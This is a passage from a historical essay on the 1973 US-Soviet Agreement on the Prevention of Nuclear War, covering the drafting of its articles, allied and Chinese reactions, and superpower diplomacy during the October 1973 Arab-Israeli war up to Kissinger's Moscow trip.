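| Nuclear war | The two states will exclude it "between them" | They will also exclude it between either of them and any other country | The gap that left China exposed |

The word "objective" made the largest difference. It allowed a government to keep planning for first use of nuclear weapons while saying that it would remove the danger of nuclear use when conditions allowed. An outright agreement to remove that danger would have been hard to reconcile with such planning. The White House comments describe renunciation as a future goal that depends on acceptable international behaviour.

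Some changes strengthened the text. Moscow had put the nuclear promise first and described crises between the superpowers only as a matter of "great importance", which committed neither side to anything. Washington cared more about crises, so it gave the nuclear promise less weight and the language on crises more, until the two were equal.

The 2006 newspaper article credits Brimelow with the sentence in which the two powers "will act in such a manner" as to avoid all these dangers. The White House comments present the same sentence as an American success and name no author. The two accounts are compatible, since the sentence is missing from the last Soviet draft but appears in the draft from Zavidovo, and Kissinger had had British wording for months. However, the Soviet draft already had the structure of Articles II to VI, so it would be an overstatement to say that Brimelow rewrote the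 treaty.

The negotiators made a few more changes before June. In Articles I and II of the Zavidovo draft, the parties "solemnly" agreed, but the signed text omits the word from both. The negotiators also changed "will" to "shall" in the article on consultations and added two short articles at the end, on duration and entry into force.

### Renouncing force, with conditions

In Article II, each party agrees "to proceed from the premise" that it will refrain from the threat or use of force against the other, the other's allies and any other country, "in circumstances which may endanger international peace and security". This sounds broader than the original Soviet proposal because it covers all force and all countries, but the two quoted qualifications narrow it.

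The phrase about circumstances was in the Soviet draft, and it leaves each government to decide whether a particular use of force endangers peace. American aircraft were bombing Cambodia on the day Nixon signed, and Washington evidently did not think that Article II applied. The other qualification was added later. In the Soviet draft the parties "will refrain" from force, whereas in the signed text they start from the premise that they will, and they can drop that premise if the facts turn out otherwise.

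For NATO the most important words are the opening ones, "in accordance with Article I and to realize the objective stated in that Article", because they connect the goal of avoiding nuclear war to the renunciation of all force. Kissinger told the Chinese that the two powers could reach the goal of never using nuclear weapons only if neither used force of any kind. So if Soviet tanks crossed into West Germany, that condition would have failed, and the United States could consider a nuclear response without breaking its word. This link was Washington's answer to the danger in the 1972 clause, which would have ruled out nuclear weapons but not an attack with tanks.

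However, this answer has to be inferred, because no article states that an attack by one side releases the other. A West German official who wanted to know whether the American guarantee still held had to either work it out from a cross-reference between two articles or ask.

Article III adds little. The parties agree to develop their relations with each other and with other countries in keeping with the agreement's purposes. The Soviet version also included a sentence stating that the agreement did not affect the interests of third countries. The White House thought it "too bilateral" and moved the idea to the preamble.

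### The duty to consult

Article IV, the consultation clause, applies whenever relations between the two powers, or between either of them and another country, "appear to involve the risk of a nuclear conflict". The two powers "shall immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert the risk. They must do the same if a dispute between other countries appears to risk a nuclear war involving either power.

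The United States won that last condition. Under the Soviet draft, any nuclear risk between other countries would have triggered consultations, so the two powers could have claimed a right to intervene in a confrontation between, say, China and Britain. The White House told the Chinese that the new wording carried "no implication of a generalized right of interference".

Article IV is the only place in the agreement where the parties "shall" do something definite, which makes it a stronger commitment than anything in the Basic Principles, but it is still weak. The word "appear" makes the duty depend on each government's own perception of risk, so a government that saw no risk, or claimed to see none, would have no duty to consult. The article does not ban the use of force while consultations continue, require consultation before either side raises the alert level of its nuclear forces, or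 define what counts as consultation.

Kissinger described the agreement to the Chinese in much stronger terms. He said it legally obliged the Soviet Union to consult Washington "before taking any military acts", so a Soviet attack without consultation would give the United States and China a "basis for common action" that they lacked. The written comments are more careful and cover only a threatened nuclear war between the Soviet Union and a third country. Even in that case, Moscow could have met the letter of Article IV by contacting Washington shortly before it struck. Kleiman thought the Soviets might use the agreement to claim they were free to act against China once they had informed the Americans, though Kissinger denied it.

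### Allies, self-defence and duration

Article V leaves each party "free to inform" its allies, other countries, the UN Security Council and the Secretary-General about the progress and outcome of consultations. The Soviet draft listed only allied governments. The longer list allowed Washington to inform China, which was not a US ally.

But "free to inform" is only a permission, and it gave NATO governments no right to be told about consultations or to take part in them. In a fact sheet issued on the day of the signing, the White House claimed that the article ruled out secret bilateral consultations. Kleiman pointed out that it did not, since either power could choose to say nothing.

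Under Article VI, the agreement does not affect the right of individual and collective self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, the Charter's provisions on peace and security, or either party's obligations to other countries "in treaties, agreements, and other appropriate documents". Collective self-defence is the legal basis of NATO, so this article matters most to the allies. If the Soviet Union attacked one of them, the United States could still defend it with whatever weapons it chose.

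The Americans added the last phrase to cover China, because the Soviet draft protected obligations in treaties and agreements and the United States had neither with Beijing. They meant the phrase, which was first "other appropriate instruments" and later "other appropriate documents", to include communiqués and even private letters from the president. Dobrynin soon asked Kissinger, on Brezhnev's behalf, whether Washington had a formal agreement with China. Kissinger replied that there was no agreement but there were "appropriate instruments", using the phrase from the draft they had just negotiated.

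Like the twelfth of the Basic Principles, Article VI preserved both sides' obligations to other countries, including Moscow's under its treaty of friendship with Egypt.

Under Article VII, the agreement is "of unlimited duration". The 1972 ABM Treaty was also unlimited, but either side could withdraw on six months' notice if it judged that its supreme interests were at stake. The 1973 Agreement has no withdrawal clause, presumably because nobody thought a government would need one to stop pursuing an objective. Article VIII brought the agreement into force on signature, and Congress did not vote on it.

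### Why Nixon and Kissinger signed

Kissinger gave different people different reasons. In August 1972 he told Brimelow that the administration did not want to look like either hawks or doves. It could act firmly when necessary only if the public saw that it was ready to work for détente, so it did not want to rebuff Brezhnev. He compared negotiating with the Soviets to peeling an onion, because they began with an extreme position and fell back when Washington reacted coolly, until there was a chance of talks "in which their teeth could be drawn". Nixon seems to have thought similarly. In a partly inaudible recording of 3 May 1973, he appears to tell Kissinger that they had to accept the agreement to get somewhere on matters like SALT.

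The White House comments of May 1973 show a more ambitious aim: Washington wanted wording that would let it treat a Soviet violation as a broken promise, and so justify American action if Moscow tried to establish hegemony. This was Nixon's old idea of using the declaration as a tool, and it conflicted with Washington's wish to avoid being bound. The Americans had spent a year turning obligations into objectives and promises into premises. Because the same words applied to the Soviet Union, loosening them for Washington would also make it harder to show that Moscow had broken the agreement.

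European officials suspected a simpler explanation, that Brezhnev had taken advantage of Nixon's need for a successful summit as the Watergate scandal worsened in the spring of 1973. Watergate may have made it harder for Nixon to abandon the talks in their final months, but it does not explain why his administration pursued them in the first place. Kissinger had decided to keep the talks going by August 1972, when Nixon was heading for an easy re-election.

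Some American officials told Kleiman that Washington had accepted the agreement as an alternative to a pledge of no first use. This explanation fits the drafts better than any other. Brezhnev wanted a signature on something to do with nuclear war, and refusing him again would have had drawbacks, so Kissinger gave him a document with nuclear war in its title but without that pledge.

### Condominium: the reaction in Europe

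Brezhnev played up the agreement's importance. His spokesman called it "one of the most significant agreements in contemporary international relations", and Soviet commentators ranked it first among the 20 or so agreements the two countries had reached since May 1972. Brezhnev said the two powers bore a "special responsibility" for world peace, which was close to what the allies feared. In the joint communiqué, reproduced in the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Summit II, 1973*, both leaders called the agreement "a historical landmark".

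American officials played down the agreement. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly said that it did "not mean a hell of a lot". Kissinger gave reporters the impression that it was not binding, then tried to take this back, presumably because the Soviets had noticed. He also stressed that the idea had come from Moscow and that the United States had turned it down twice before. Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that the administration avoided publicizing the agreement because its European allies were so wary of it.

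The allies' main charge was that the agreement created a condominium, or joint rule by the two superpowers. If Washington and Moscow had to consult each other whenever nuclear war threatened, they would decide Europe's future at the worst moments of a European crisis, and the Europeans would hear about it afterwards. Kissinger reinforced this fear when he told reporters, meaning it as praise, that such an agreement might have prevented several of the Berlin crises. To West Germans, this suggested that the Americans would talk to the Soviets first in the next crisis over Berlin.

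West Germany had the most to lose and protested longest. Its officials asked whether the United States would now have to consult Moscow before defending an ally under attack. Kissinger replied on 25 June that Article VI left alliance obligations unaffected, and that Article IV was a restraint on diplomacy and "not a guide to action" once restraint had failed and war had begun. That is a fair reading of the text, but it doesn't address the hours or days before a war, when both governments would be moving troops and the allies would most want American support. Walter Scheel, the foreign minister, flew to Washington on 11 July, reportedly to press the point. Georg Leber, the defence minister, followed within a week and came home with an assurance that the agreement would lapse the moment the East attacked a NATO member, and that an attack on one ally would still count as an attack on all.

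Leber's assurance is more precise than anything in the agreement, but it was given only orally and in private. A Bonn newspaper, the *General-Anzeiger*, still suspected that after a conventional attack Washington would try talking to Moscow before it risked a nuclear war. No wording could have removed that suspicion, because it came from the nuclear balance. Kissinger had said in April that the West no longer had the nuclear superiority that once let it rely on massive retaliation.

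French officials opposed the agreement and also had an old grievance. Between 1958 and 1962, President Charles de Gaulle had repeatedly asked the United States to promise to consult France and Britain about nuclear dangers anywhere in the world. The United States had refused, but it now made such a promise to the Soviet Union.

The British shared the French and German doubts, although they had helped to write the text. A West German minister told Kleiman that among the NATO allies only Heath, Chancellor Willy Brandt and President Georges Pompidou had known of the agreement in advance, and only in the final stages. But Brimelow's record shows that Heath's government had known for almost a year. Brandt took his promise of secrecy so literally that he told neither his foreign minister nor his defence minister, and he sent his comments to Washington without any expert advice. The North Atlantic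 Council, where the allies' ambassadors meet, took up the agreement on the day Nixon signed it.

The secrecy probably did as much damage as the text. As a Harvard professor in 1961, Kissinger had warned that separate talks between Western leaders and Moscow breed distrust among allies, whatever is said in them. Some Americans argued that the agreement merely wrote down existing practice. This was reasonable as far as it went, since Moscow and Washington had consulted over the hot line during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war without any agreement. But if the text changed so little, the allies could ask why Kissinger had hidden it from them.

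### China

Kissinger kept Beijing better informed than most of NATO. By his own account, he had given the Chinese every earlier draft. On 15 May he handed over the latest one in the Map Room, which he said he used for meetings he wanted kept secret. "Of course, no one knows we are giving you this," he told them. The Chinese also wanted secrecy, and agreed to say, if anyone saw them leave, that they had come about a demonstration at which protesters had burned the Chinese flag.

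Kissinger answered the charge of condominium by saying that Washington would not need a treaty to set one up with Moscow and had already received many offers. He said the agreement's aims were to gain time and to create a legal case against the Soviet Union that would also cover countries without an American guarantee. In a point that one of the Chinese asked him to repeat, he said he wanted any Soviet attack to come suddenly, during a period of relaxed relations, because a long build-up of tension would confuse the question of blame.

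As evidence of the danger, Kissinger reported that Brezhnev had told him after a hunt at Zavidovo that their two countries had a joint duty to stop China from becoming a major nuclear power. Kissinger answered that Washington recognised no such duty. Dobrynin later made sure Kissinger understood that Brezhnev had been serious. According to Kleiman, Kissinger gave Heath a similar account at a dinner in Downing Street on 9 May, quoting Brezhnev as saying that Moscow could not "remain indifferent" to the Chinese threat for much longer.

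Kissinger said publicly on 25 June that it was hard to imagine any attack on China that would not endanger international peace, and that such an attack would therefore be inconsistent with the agreement. This was the most concrete use anyone in Washington found for Article II. The pledge probably would not have restrained the Soviet Union. As Kleiman argued, Soviet leaders would launch such a dangerous attack only if they feared something worse, and a pledge to Nixon would not have weighed much against that fear.

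The Chinese still disliked the agreement, much as the Europeans and the Japanese did. To Beijing, an American promise to consult Moscow could look like the partnership that Brezhnev had proposed over lunch. Nixon and Kissinger expected trouble, and on the morning of the signing they discussed China's possible response and a letter from Nixon to Zhou, according to the topic log in the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Tape 946, Conversation 5 (946-005)*. Japan had even less warning than China. After his first meeting with Kissinger, Brimelow noted that Japan was the main subject on the British list that he had not managed to raise.

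### Kissinger's verdict

In *Years of Upheaval* (1982), the second volume of his memoirs, Kissinger wrote that the agreement had "achieved little that was positive". That is a harsh verdict from one of its main authors, but it is mostly fair if the agreement is judged by the aims he described to the Chinese in May 1973.

Washington had wanted to avoid any impression of a US–Soviet condominium, but by July this was the allied governments' main complaint. It had also wanted to gain time for China. The Soviet Union did not attack China, but there is no sign that the agreement was the reason. Kissinger could claim more success in the negotiation itself, because Moscow began by asking for a promise that might have undone NATO's defence and settled for one that left American nuclear plans unchanged. But Washington could also have avoided the original promise by refusing to negotiate, though it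 would have lost some of Brezhnev's goodwill.

Washington's remaining aim was a text it could cite against Moscow after a breach. Nixon did not expect the agreement to stop anyone from starting a war. "Every war starts by breaking a treaty," he told his press secretary on the day he signed it. Brezhnev was already warning the Americans that a war was coming in the Middle East.

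## Soviet foreknowledge, warnings and arms supply in the October 1973 war

Sadat had begun to lose patience with both superpowers a year before the Washington summit, partly because of the communiqué of the 1972 Moscow summit. The text, which Malik and Bush sent to the Security Council, has only four sentences on the Middle East. In them, the two governments supported a peaceful settlement under Resolution 242, the Council's 1967 formula of Israeli withdrawal in return for peace. They also backed the UN mediator, Gunnar Jarring, and said that a settlement would let them consider steps "to bring about a military relaxation in that area".

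Sadat wrote in his memoirs that the communiqué came as a violent shock. Israel held the Sinai peninsula and had the stronger army, so he took military relaxation to mean that Egypt would stay weak and Israel would stay where it was. The communiqué did not say this, because it put relaxation after a settlement, but his suspicion was still reasonable. Neither superpower wanted a war over Sinai, and in Moscow they had also reached a tentative working agreement on general principles for a settlement, as Kissinger reminded Nixon a year later in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*.

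### The advisers leave and the weapons return

In July 1972 Sadat expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers. According to *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003), he wanted closer ties with Washington, which responded slowly. Kissinger thought the expulsion might be "the high water mark for the Soviet offensive in the Middle East".

Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez, whose argument the Washington Institute has summarised, call the break a deception and say that the Soviets never truly left. They quote an Egyptian general who said 25 years later that the expulsion was the most effective part of Sadat's plan to mislead Israel and the United States. The expulsion may well have misled them, but this does not show that Moscow was involved in the plan. The Russian recollections in The Cairo Review's *The 1973 October War and the Soviet Union* suggest a more complicated history, in which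 Soviet commanders had wanted to reduce their presence in Egypt well before 1972, the Politburo overruled them in April 1971, and relations with Sadat steadily worsened.

Moscow was unwilling to lose Egypt altogether, and by early 1973 it was sending weapons again on a large scale. Sadat told *Newsweek* that spring that he was satisfied with Soviet supplies and that the "time has come for a shock". Burr notes that nobody at the time believed he had a plan, but he had secretly made the basic decision for war in October 1972. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who interviewed Soviet and American officials for *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), describe Soviet leaders who had advised Sadat against war but feared losing him if they refused him weapons.

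The renewed deliveries broke no explicit promise. The Basic Principles do not mention arms sales, and the twelfth principle protected the Soviet treaty of friendship with Egypt. Americans could argue that the weapons were an indirect effort to obtain unilateral advantage, which the second principle deplored. But the Nixon administration had itself given Israel more than a billion dollars in military credits, and in May 1973 the press reported that it planned to supply more Phantom jets.

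### Brezhnev's warnings, March to September 1973

Brezhnev gave his first warning of 1973 in a written message to Nixon on 14 March. Egypt's war minister, Ahmed Ismail, had told him on a visit to Moscow that the Egyptians preferred a peaceful settlement but were coming to believe that a military confrontation with Israel might be unavoidable, and that they had to prepare for one. Brezhnev asked for "agreed steps directed at settlement of the Middle East situation", according to the Office of the Historian. The message was more pointed than anything he said later at the summit, because it passed on what an ally's war minister had told him in private. Sadat probably would not have minded, since he wanted Washington to worry.

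Brezhnev raised the Middle East with Kissinger several times at Zavidovo in May 1973. Kissinger reported that Brezhnev feared a conflict before, during or shortly after his visit to the United States, in a message that Scowcroft (1973) passed to Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Brezhnev also said that he could restrain the Arabs only if they saw some hope of a settlement. Kissinger told him that Washington shared his concern about war and would cooperate seriously, and suggested waiting until he had met Hafez Ismail, Sadat's national security adviser.

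American analysts had their own evidence. Early in May, National Security Council staff listed Arab movements of bombers and anti-aircraft missiles, higher alert levels and reports of war planning. They could not tell whether Egypt meant to attack or was applying psychological pressure, and they thought an attack within six weeks unlikely. At the end of the month, an analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau put the chance of major fighting within six months at better than even. War began just over four months later.

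In his briefing memorandum for the June summit, Kissinger wrote that he thought Brezhnev's concern was genuine, because if Israel began to defeat the Arabs, Brezhnev would have to decide whether to help them and risk a confrontation with the United States. But Kissinger thought Brezhnev had no ideas for a settlement and just expected Washington to "deliver the Israelis". He also considered the principles Gromyko had produced at Zavidovo a step back from those of 1972.

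The most dramatic warning came on 23 June, the last night of Brezhnev's stay at Nixon's house in San Clemente, California. At about ten o'clock the Secret Service telephoned Kissinger to say that Brezhnev wanted to see the president, who was asleep. Kissinger later called this "a gross breach of protocol" and a ploy to separate Nixon from his advisers, in a passage from his memoirs reprinted in the Nixon Library's *June 23, 1973*. The meeting began at 10:30. Brezhnev said, "we must put this warlike situation to an end", and pressed for agreed principles, including guarantees of Israeli withdrawal from Arab territory. Nixon called the matter one of "highest urgency" but would not decide anything that evening. Kissinger complained in a private note that it was typical of the Soviets to spring the subject on them at the last moment.

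Historians have described the same conversation differently. The State Department historians wrote in 1985 that Brezhnev "tried to bully Nixon into a secret deal". Burr, working from the American record, calls Brezhnev's emphasis on the danger prescient. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, also takes the approach seriously in *Détente and Confrontation* (1985). The two descriptions are compatible, because Brezhnev gave an accurate warning but also pressed Nixon to accept the full Arab position on territory without time to think. That pressure made the warning easy to dismiss as a bargaining tactic.

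Burr says that the Soviets knew nothing of Sadat's decisions until October, so in June Brezhnev could warn of a war but not of a particular attack. His public statements were milder than his private warning. His joint communiqué with Nixon expressed "deep concern", and he told American television viewers that the situation was "very acute", according to JTA's *U.S. and S.U. Issue Joint Communique*. On 28 September, eight days before the war, Gromyko told Nixon at the White House that they might all wake up one day to find a real conflagration in the region.

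### Keeping Moscow out of the negotiations

The Americans also put Brezhnev off because they wanted to manage Arab–Israeli diplomacy themselves, and Kissinger was already talking secretly to Hafez Ismail. On 8 March Kissinger reported to Nixon that he had told Dobrynin there was no point in detailed US–Soviet discussions while Washington was negotiating directly with the Egyptians. Dobrynin did not object at the time.

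Kissinger favoured a step-by-step approach in which Egypt would start talks without assurance of recovering all its territory. In his June memorandum, he gave Brezhnev a different role in this plan from the one Brezhnev wanted. He wrote that the summit could help convince Sadat that Moscow would not change the American position and that he had "no real choice but to proceed as we propose".

On 3 July Kissinger described the summit to Simcha Dinitz, Israel's ambassador, in terms that would have confirmed Brezhnev's suspicions. "The Soviets raised it every day, but we avoided it until Wednesday," he said, according to the White House memorandum of the conversation. At San Clemente the Soviets asked for a return to the 1967 borders, along with guarantees, security zones and rules for international waterways. Brezhnev promised that the agreement would never leave the room. The discussion "got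 very nasty", and he offered to drop everything except the borders. After he left California, the Americans sent him a revised list of principles, which he never acknowledged.

Dinitz objected to the new list, and Kissinger assured him that it would come to nothing. He said that until Egypt accepted principles vague enough for both sides to interpret differently, "we must give the illusion of movement" and avoid a showdown. He evidently wanted to keep talks going while he waited for Egypt to lower its terms. He was speaking to an anxious ally and had reason to exaggerate how little he had given away, but his account agrees with Gromyko's earlier complaint to him that the Americans did not seem serious. Gromyko had also told him that Moscow had decisions to make "on deliveries", presumably of arms.

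Nothing in the accords obliged the United States to share a peace process with the Soviet Union. The fifth of the Basic Principles only reaffirmed both countries' readiness to continue "exchanging views on problems of mutual interest", and Kissinger could say that he had listened to Gromyko's views. The third principle, which committed both countries to do "everything in their power" to prevent conflicts, is harder for Washington to satisfy. If it required Moscow to restrain Sadat, it also required Washington to take a negotiated settlement more seriously than it did in the summer of 1973.

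### What Moscow learned in the last days

Sadat summoned the Soviet ambassador, Vladimir Vinogradov, on 3 October. By his own account, he told Vinogradov that Egypt and Syria had decided to go to war, did not say when, and asked what the Soviet attitude would be. Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, gave the date to the Soviet ambassador in Damascus the next day. Victor Israelyan, then a senior official in the Soviet foreign ministry, was in a small group that Gromyko called together on 4 October. He recalls in *Inside the Kremlin During the Yom Kippur War* that Gromyko told them the attack would start at two in the afternoon on 6 October, which is when it began.

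Moscow had about two days' notice of the attack and used it to fly the families of Soviet personnel out of Egypt and Syria on 4 and 5 October. The request for the evacuation flights offended Sadat, who took it as a sign that Moscow had no confidence in his army. The flights could also have revealed his planned attack. American and Israeli intelligence noticed them, but many analysts thought that the Arabs and the Soviets might have quarrelled again, as in 1972. Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, later said, "we were brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves".

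The simplest explanation for the evacuation is that Soviet leaders feared Israeli air raids and put their own people's safety ahead of Egypt's secret. They must have known that satellites and listening posts would detect it, but it was probably not a deliberate hint to Washington. A telephone call would have been a much better way to send one, and Dobrynin could reach Kissinger at any hour, yet Moscow told the Americans nothing.

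Kissinger, who had replaced Rogers as secretary of state in September, confronted Dobrynin about this on the first day of the war. Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* (1973) records Kissinger citing the evacuation as proof that Moscow had known of the attack. Kissinger added that there had been "convenient occasions in recent days" to tell Nixon in confidence, and that the silence had left an unpleasant impression on the president, who valued his confidential relations with the Soviet leadership. Kissinger was right that Moscow had known. Dobrynin "decisively rejected" the charge, but the specific point he makes in his report is that the Soviet Union had neither directed nor encouraged the attack.

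### Did either accord require a warning?

Kissinger's complaint on 6 October was about trust between leaders. He did not cite an article of either agreement, and it would have been hard to find one that applied.

The consultation clause applied only when there appeared to be a risk of nuclear war. Soviet leaders knew on 4 October that two of their client states were about to attack Israel with conventional weapons, so they could say that they saw no such risk.

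Washington has a better case under the more general clauses. Article I of the 1973 Agreement says the parties "will act in such a manner as to prevent" situations that could dangerously worsen their relations, and Brezhnev had been saying since the spring that a Middle East war would be such a situation. He could have tried to prevent it by telling Nixon of the coming attack, since Nixon could have told the Israelis and they could have called up their reserves. The third of the Basic Principles supports the same argument, because it commits both powers to do "everything in their power" to prevent conflicts that would increase international tensions.

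In his June memorandum, before the war, Kissinger suggested that the summit discuss how the two powers would behave if fighting broke out again. The governments could present the result publicly as a follow-on to the Basic Principles, and the communiqué might even affirm an "intent not to seek any special advantage if hostilities resume". Kissinger probably would not have suggested this if he thought the existing texts already covered the case. Nixon underlined most of the sentence proposing the discussion, but the summit produced no such understanding, and Kissinger assured Dinitz that there were "no agreements other than the communique".

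One part of the Soviet defence was that Moscow had already warned Washington. Dobrynin told Kissinger on 9 October that Brezhnev had "repeatedly warned" the president and had received only "evasive answers and vague promises". The next day he delivered a formal statement in which, by his own record, the Soviet leaders said that they had not supported a resumption of hostilities but had told Nixon more than once that it could come at any moment. American records confirm these warnings, but they do not account for the two days when Moscow knew the date and hour of the attack. A warning on 4 October would have given Israel a reason to mobilise, whereas the general warning in June was a reason to negotiate.

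The second and stronger part of the defence was that no government could betray an ally's battle plan to the ally's enemy. Anything Brezhnev told Nixon would very likely have gone straight to Israel. At the 3 July meeting, for instance, Kissinger had given Dinitz a copy of the principles he had just sent to Brezhnev. Egyptian and Syrian soldiers would have died because of a Soviet disclosure, and Moscow would have immediately lost its position in the Arab world. Both accords also preserved Moscow's obligations under its 1971 treaty with Egypt. Those obligations did not include helping Egypt start a war, but informing on Egypt would have defeated the treaty's purpose.

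Kissinger came close to accepting this in public. At his 12 October news conference (Jewish Virtual Library, *Press Conference by US Secretary of State Dr. Henry Kissinger*, 1973), he said his main aim was to stop the fighting. Asked about Soviet foreknowledge, he answered that one would expect closer consultation in an ideal world, but that revealing advance information would have been a heavy responsibility in a region as volatile as the Middle East. He had been much angrier on the telephone to Dobrynin. By 12 October he needed Soviet help with a ceasefire, and accusing Moscow of breaking the accords would not have helped him get it.

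### Ceasefire soundings, 6–13 October

On 6 October Kissinger wanted both powers to call in the Security Council for a ceasefire and a return to the lines from which the war had started. Moscow doubted the value of convening the Council. Kissinger told Dobrynin that American military experts expected an Israeli counteroffensive by 9 or 10 October, which might continue towards Cairo and Damascus. The Arabs, he said, would then beg for a ceasefire, and he advised Moscow to persuade its friends to accept one while they were still ahead.

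On the evening of 6 October, the Soviet diplomat Vinogradov was already asking Sadat about a ceasefire, which he said Assad had requested. Sadat refused, and Assad denied having asked. Moscow wanted the fighting to stop with Egyptian troops on the east bank of the Suez Canal, while Washington wanted them back on the west bank.

Dobrynin advised his government that day to seek a ceasefire in place if the Arab offensive was succeeding, followed by an international conference, so that the Arabs could turn their first victories into political gains before the fighting went against them. He also warned that it was not in Soviet interests for the Americans alone to arrange a settlement "while we remain on the sidelines". His advice came more from fear of being excluded than from a plan to expand, but the second principle does not distinguish between seeking an advantage and trying not to lose one.

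For a few days the American and Soviet positions converged. By 12 October Washington was ready to accept a ceasefire with the armies where they stood, and hoped Britain would propose it. The British feared that Egypt would reject the plan and embarrass them. Dobrynin would not guarantee Egypt's behaviour but promised that Moscow would keep its word about its own position. Kissinger said he was ready to take the risk, and that if Egypt refused, both great powers would have been "taken in".

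Sadat did refuse. On 13 October Dobrynin delivered a message from Brezhnev, who still favoured a ceasefire but now wanted the same resolution to provide for Israeli withdrawal from all the territory taken in 1967. Brezhnev also suspected the Americans of delaying to see how the battle developed. Kissinger replied by telephone that the United States would veto any such resolution. He warned of "the most serious crisis in relations at the highest level" and said that if Moscow was only going to pass on Sadat's views, it might be easier for Washington to deal with Sadat directly.

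The threat was credible because Kissinger had been in touch with Cairo throughout the war. According to Dobrynin, Kissinger also expressed Nixon's regret at the failure to find a peaceful solution that gave neither country "unilateral advantages", the closest he came in these exchanges to quoting the Basic Principles. He used the phrase to describe a ceasefire that would leave Egypt holding the canal and Israel holding most of Sinai. Dobrynin did not dispute the phrase, but replied that a just settlement would benefit Israel too and that Moscow had never deceived the president.

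Kissinger had hoped that Moscow would spare the United States a veto and a large arms shipment to Israel, both of which would damage American standing with the Arabs. In his report home, Dobrynin wrote that Kissinger understood such damage "did not really worry us", an admission that fits badly with the pledge.

### The appeal to other Arab states

While Soviet diplomats discussed a ceasefire, their government urged other Arab states to help Egypt and Syria fight. Brezhnev wrote to Algeria's president, Houari Boumedienne, that Egypt and Syria must not stand alone. On 9 October Kissinger told Dobrynin that the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Amman had asked for an urgent audience with King Hussein of Jordan and told him it was time for all Arab countries to join the war.

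The report came from the Jordanians, who had reasons to give their American patrons an exaggerated account. Dobrynin said he knew nothing of the conversation and doubted that Kissinger had interpreted it correctly. But Moscow did not deny the report in its formal reply on 10 October. It asked what Kissinger expected, and said that the Soviet Union had always publicly supported the Arabs' "just struggle" and that American officials had made many statements supporting Israel.

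Moscow's appeal to other countries to join the war is the hardest of its actions in these two weeks to reconcile with the accords. Loyalty to Egypt could justify Moscow's silence, because it required Moscow to keep Egypt's secrets and perhaps to send weapons, but it did not require Moscow to recruit new belligerents. The Soviet Union had no treaty with Jordan. Kissinger warned that if both powers encouraged their clients, events could become "uncontrollable" and end in a confrontation between them, which is very nearly the danger described in Article I.

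The practical effect was small. Iraqi units were fighting in Syria by 12 October, and Jordan sent an armoured brigade there the next day, but both governments had their own reasons for sending troops, and Hussein kept Jordan's border with Israel quiet.

### The two airlifts

Soviet transport aircraft began flying weapons and ammunition to Syria and Egypt on about 10 October. The Americans first tried to use the flights to get a ceasefire. Kissinger told Dobrynin on 13 October that Nixon had regarded them as leverage that would help Moscow win the Arabs' consent.

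Washington was also less restrained than it claimed. By the Soviet account, Kissinger told Dobrynin on 10 October that the White House was refusing Israel's requests for urgent supplies. Yet American documents show that Washington decided early to help Israel, and Nixon had agreed on 9 October to replace its losses. On 12 October Dobrynin confronted Kissinger with reports that bombs and air-to-air missiles were on their way from the United States. Kissinger replied that most of this was untrue.

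Kissinger said that large American deliveries had started slowly for the sake of détente, and that the administration would tell the public it had held back in the hope of a ceasefire. This was partly true, but according to a biography that Burr cites, he also told James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, on 12 October that Israel was near disaster because of "massive sabotage" by the Pentagon. Senator Jackson was preparing a speech asking how many Israeli soldiers had died because of Kissinger's faith in Russian assurances.

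The Soviet airlift began before the American one, whose first large transports landed in Israel on 14 October. By the US Air Force's count, the American airlift had delivered 22,395 tons in 567 flights by 14 November, over a far longer distance than the Soviet one. American estimates put the Soviet airlift at about 15,000 tons in some 930 flights over roughly the same period. Both countries sent much more by sea.

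Neither accord limited arms deliveries, and each government could say that it was only saving a client from defeat after the other had begun sending arms. The second principle could not settle the argument because it set no baseline for measuring advantage. The third principle was more awkward for both governments, because each airlift helped its recipient keep fighting while both said they wanted a ceasefire.

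The supplies also brought the superpowers' forces closer to the war. On the night of 11–12 October Israeli torpedo boats sank a Soviet merchant ship, the *Ilya Mechnikov*, in the Syrian port of Tartus. Moscow said it would take whatever measures it thought necessary to protect its shipping. On the same day Kissinger told Dobrynin that three Soviet airborne divisions were at combat readiness, and that an American response in kind could bring the two countries close to a confrontation. Dobrynin pointed to the US Sixth Fleet in the eastern Mediterranean and to a helicopter carrier on its way with several thousand marines.

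Kissinger then officially assured him, in Nixon's name, that no American soldier, pilot or ship would enter the fighting unless the Soviet Union intervened first. He said the only existing plan for intervention was for a case in which Arab armies had penetrated deep into Israel and threatened its existence. This exchange was close to the urgent consultation that Article IV called for, though neither man mentioned the article. The two had talked almost daily since the war began, and would surely have done so even without the June agreement.

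Israel's advance soon led to the ceasefire talks that diplomacy had failed to bring about. On the night of 15 October Israeli troops crossed to the west bank of the canal, and over the next three days they threatened to cut off the Egyptian army on the east bank. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, spent 16 to 19 October in Cairo trying to convince Sadat how serious this was. On the 19th, the day Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in military aid for Israel, Brezhnev invited Kissinger to Moscow to negotiate a ceasefire.

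## The ceasefire, Brezhnev's letter and the US nuclear alert, 20–26 October 1973

Kissinger had his own reasons for accepting Brezhnev's invitation. On the evening of 19 October, hours before he left, he told Schlesinger and the heads of the CIA and the Joint Chiefs that the trip would put off a ceasefire resolution for a few days, which suited him because the Israelis were winning. The trip would also help the Soviets save face and spare Washington a visit from Gromyko, who might come "with tough instructions", according to notes edited by Burr.

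### Two days in Moscow

Nixon nearly spoiled this plan by writing to Brezhnev that any commitments Kissinger made would have his "complete support". This took away the usual excuse for delay, the need to consult the president. Kissinger used it anyway, telling Brezhnev at their first session, on the night of 20 October, that he would still want to check any understanding with Nixon.

After the session Kissinger received a message that Nixon had dictated. Nixon wanted the superpowers to agree on the general terms of a permanent settlement and then press those terms on "our respective friends", because he expected neither the Israelis nor the Arabs to be rational about it. Kissinger replied that this would "totally wreck what little bargaining leverage I still have", and ignored the instruction.

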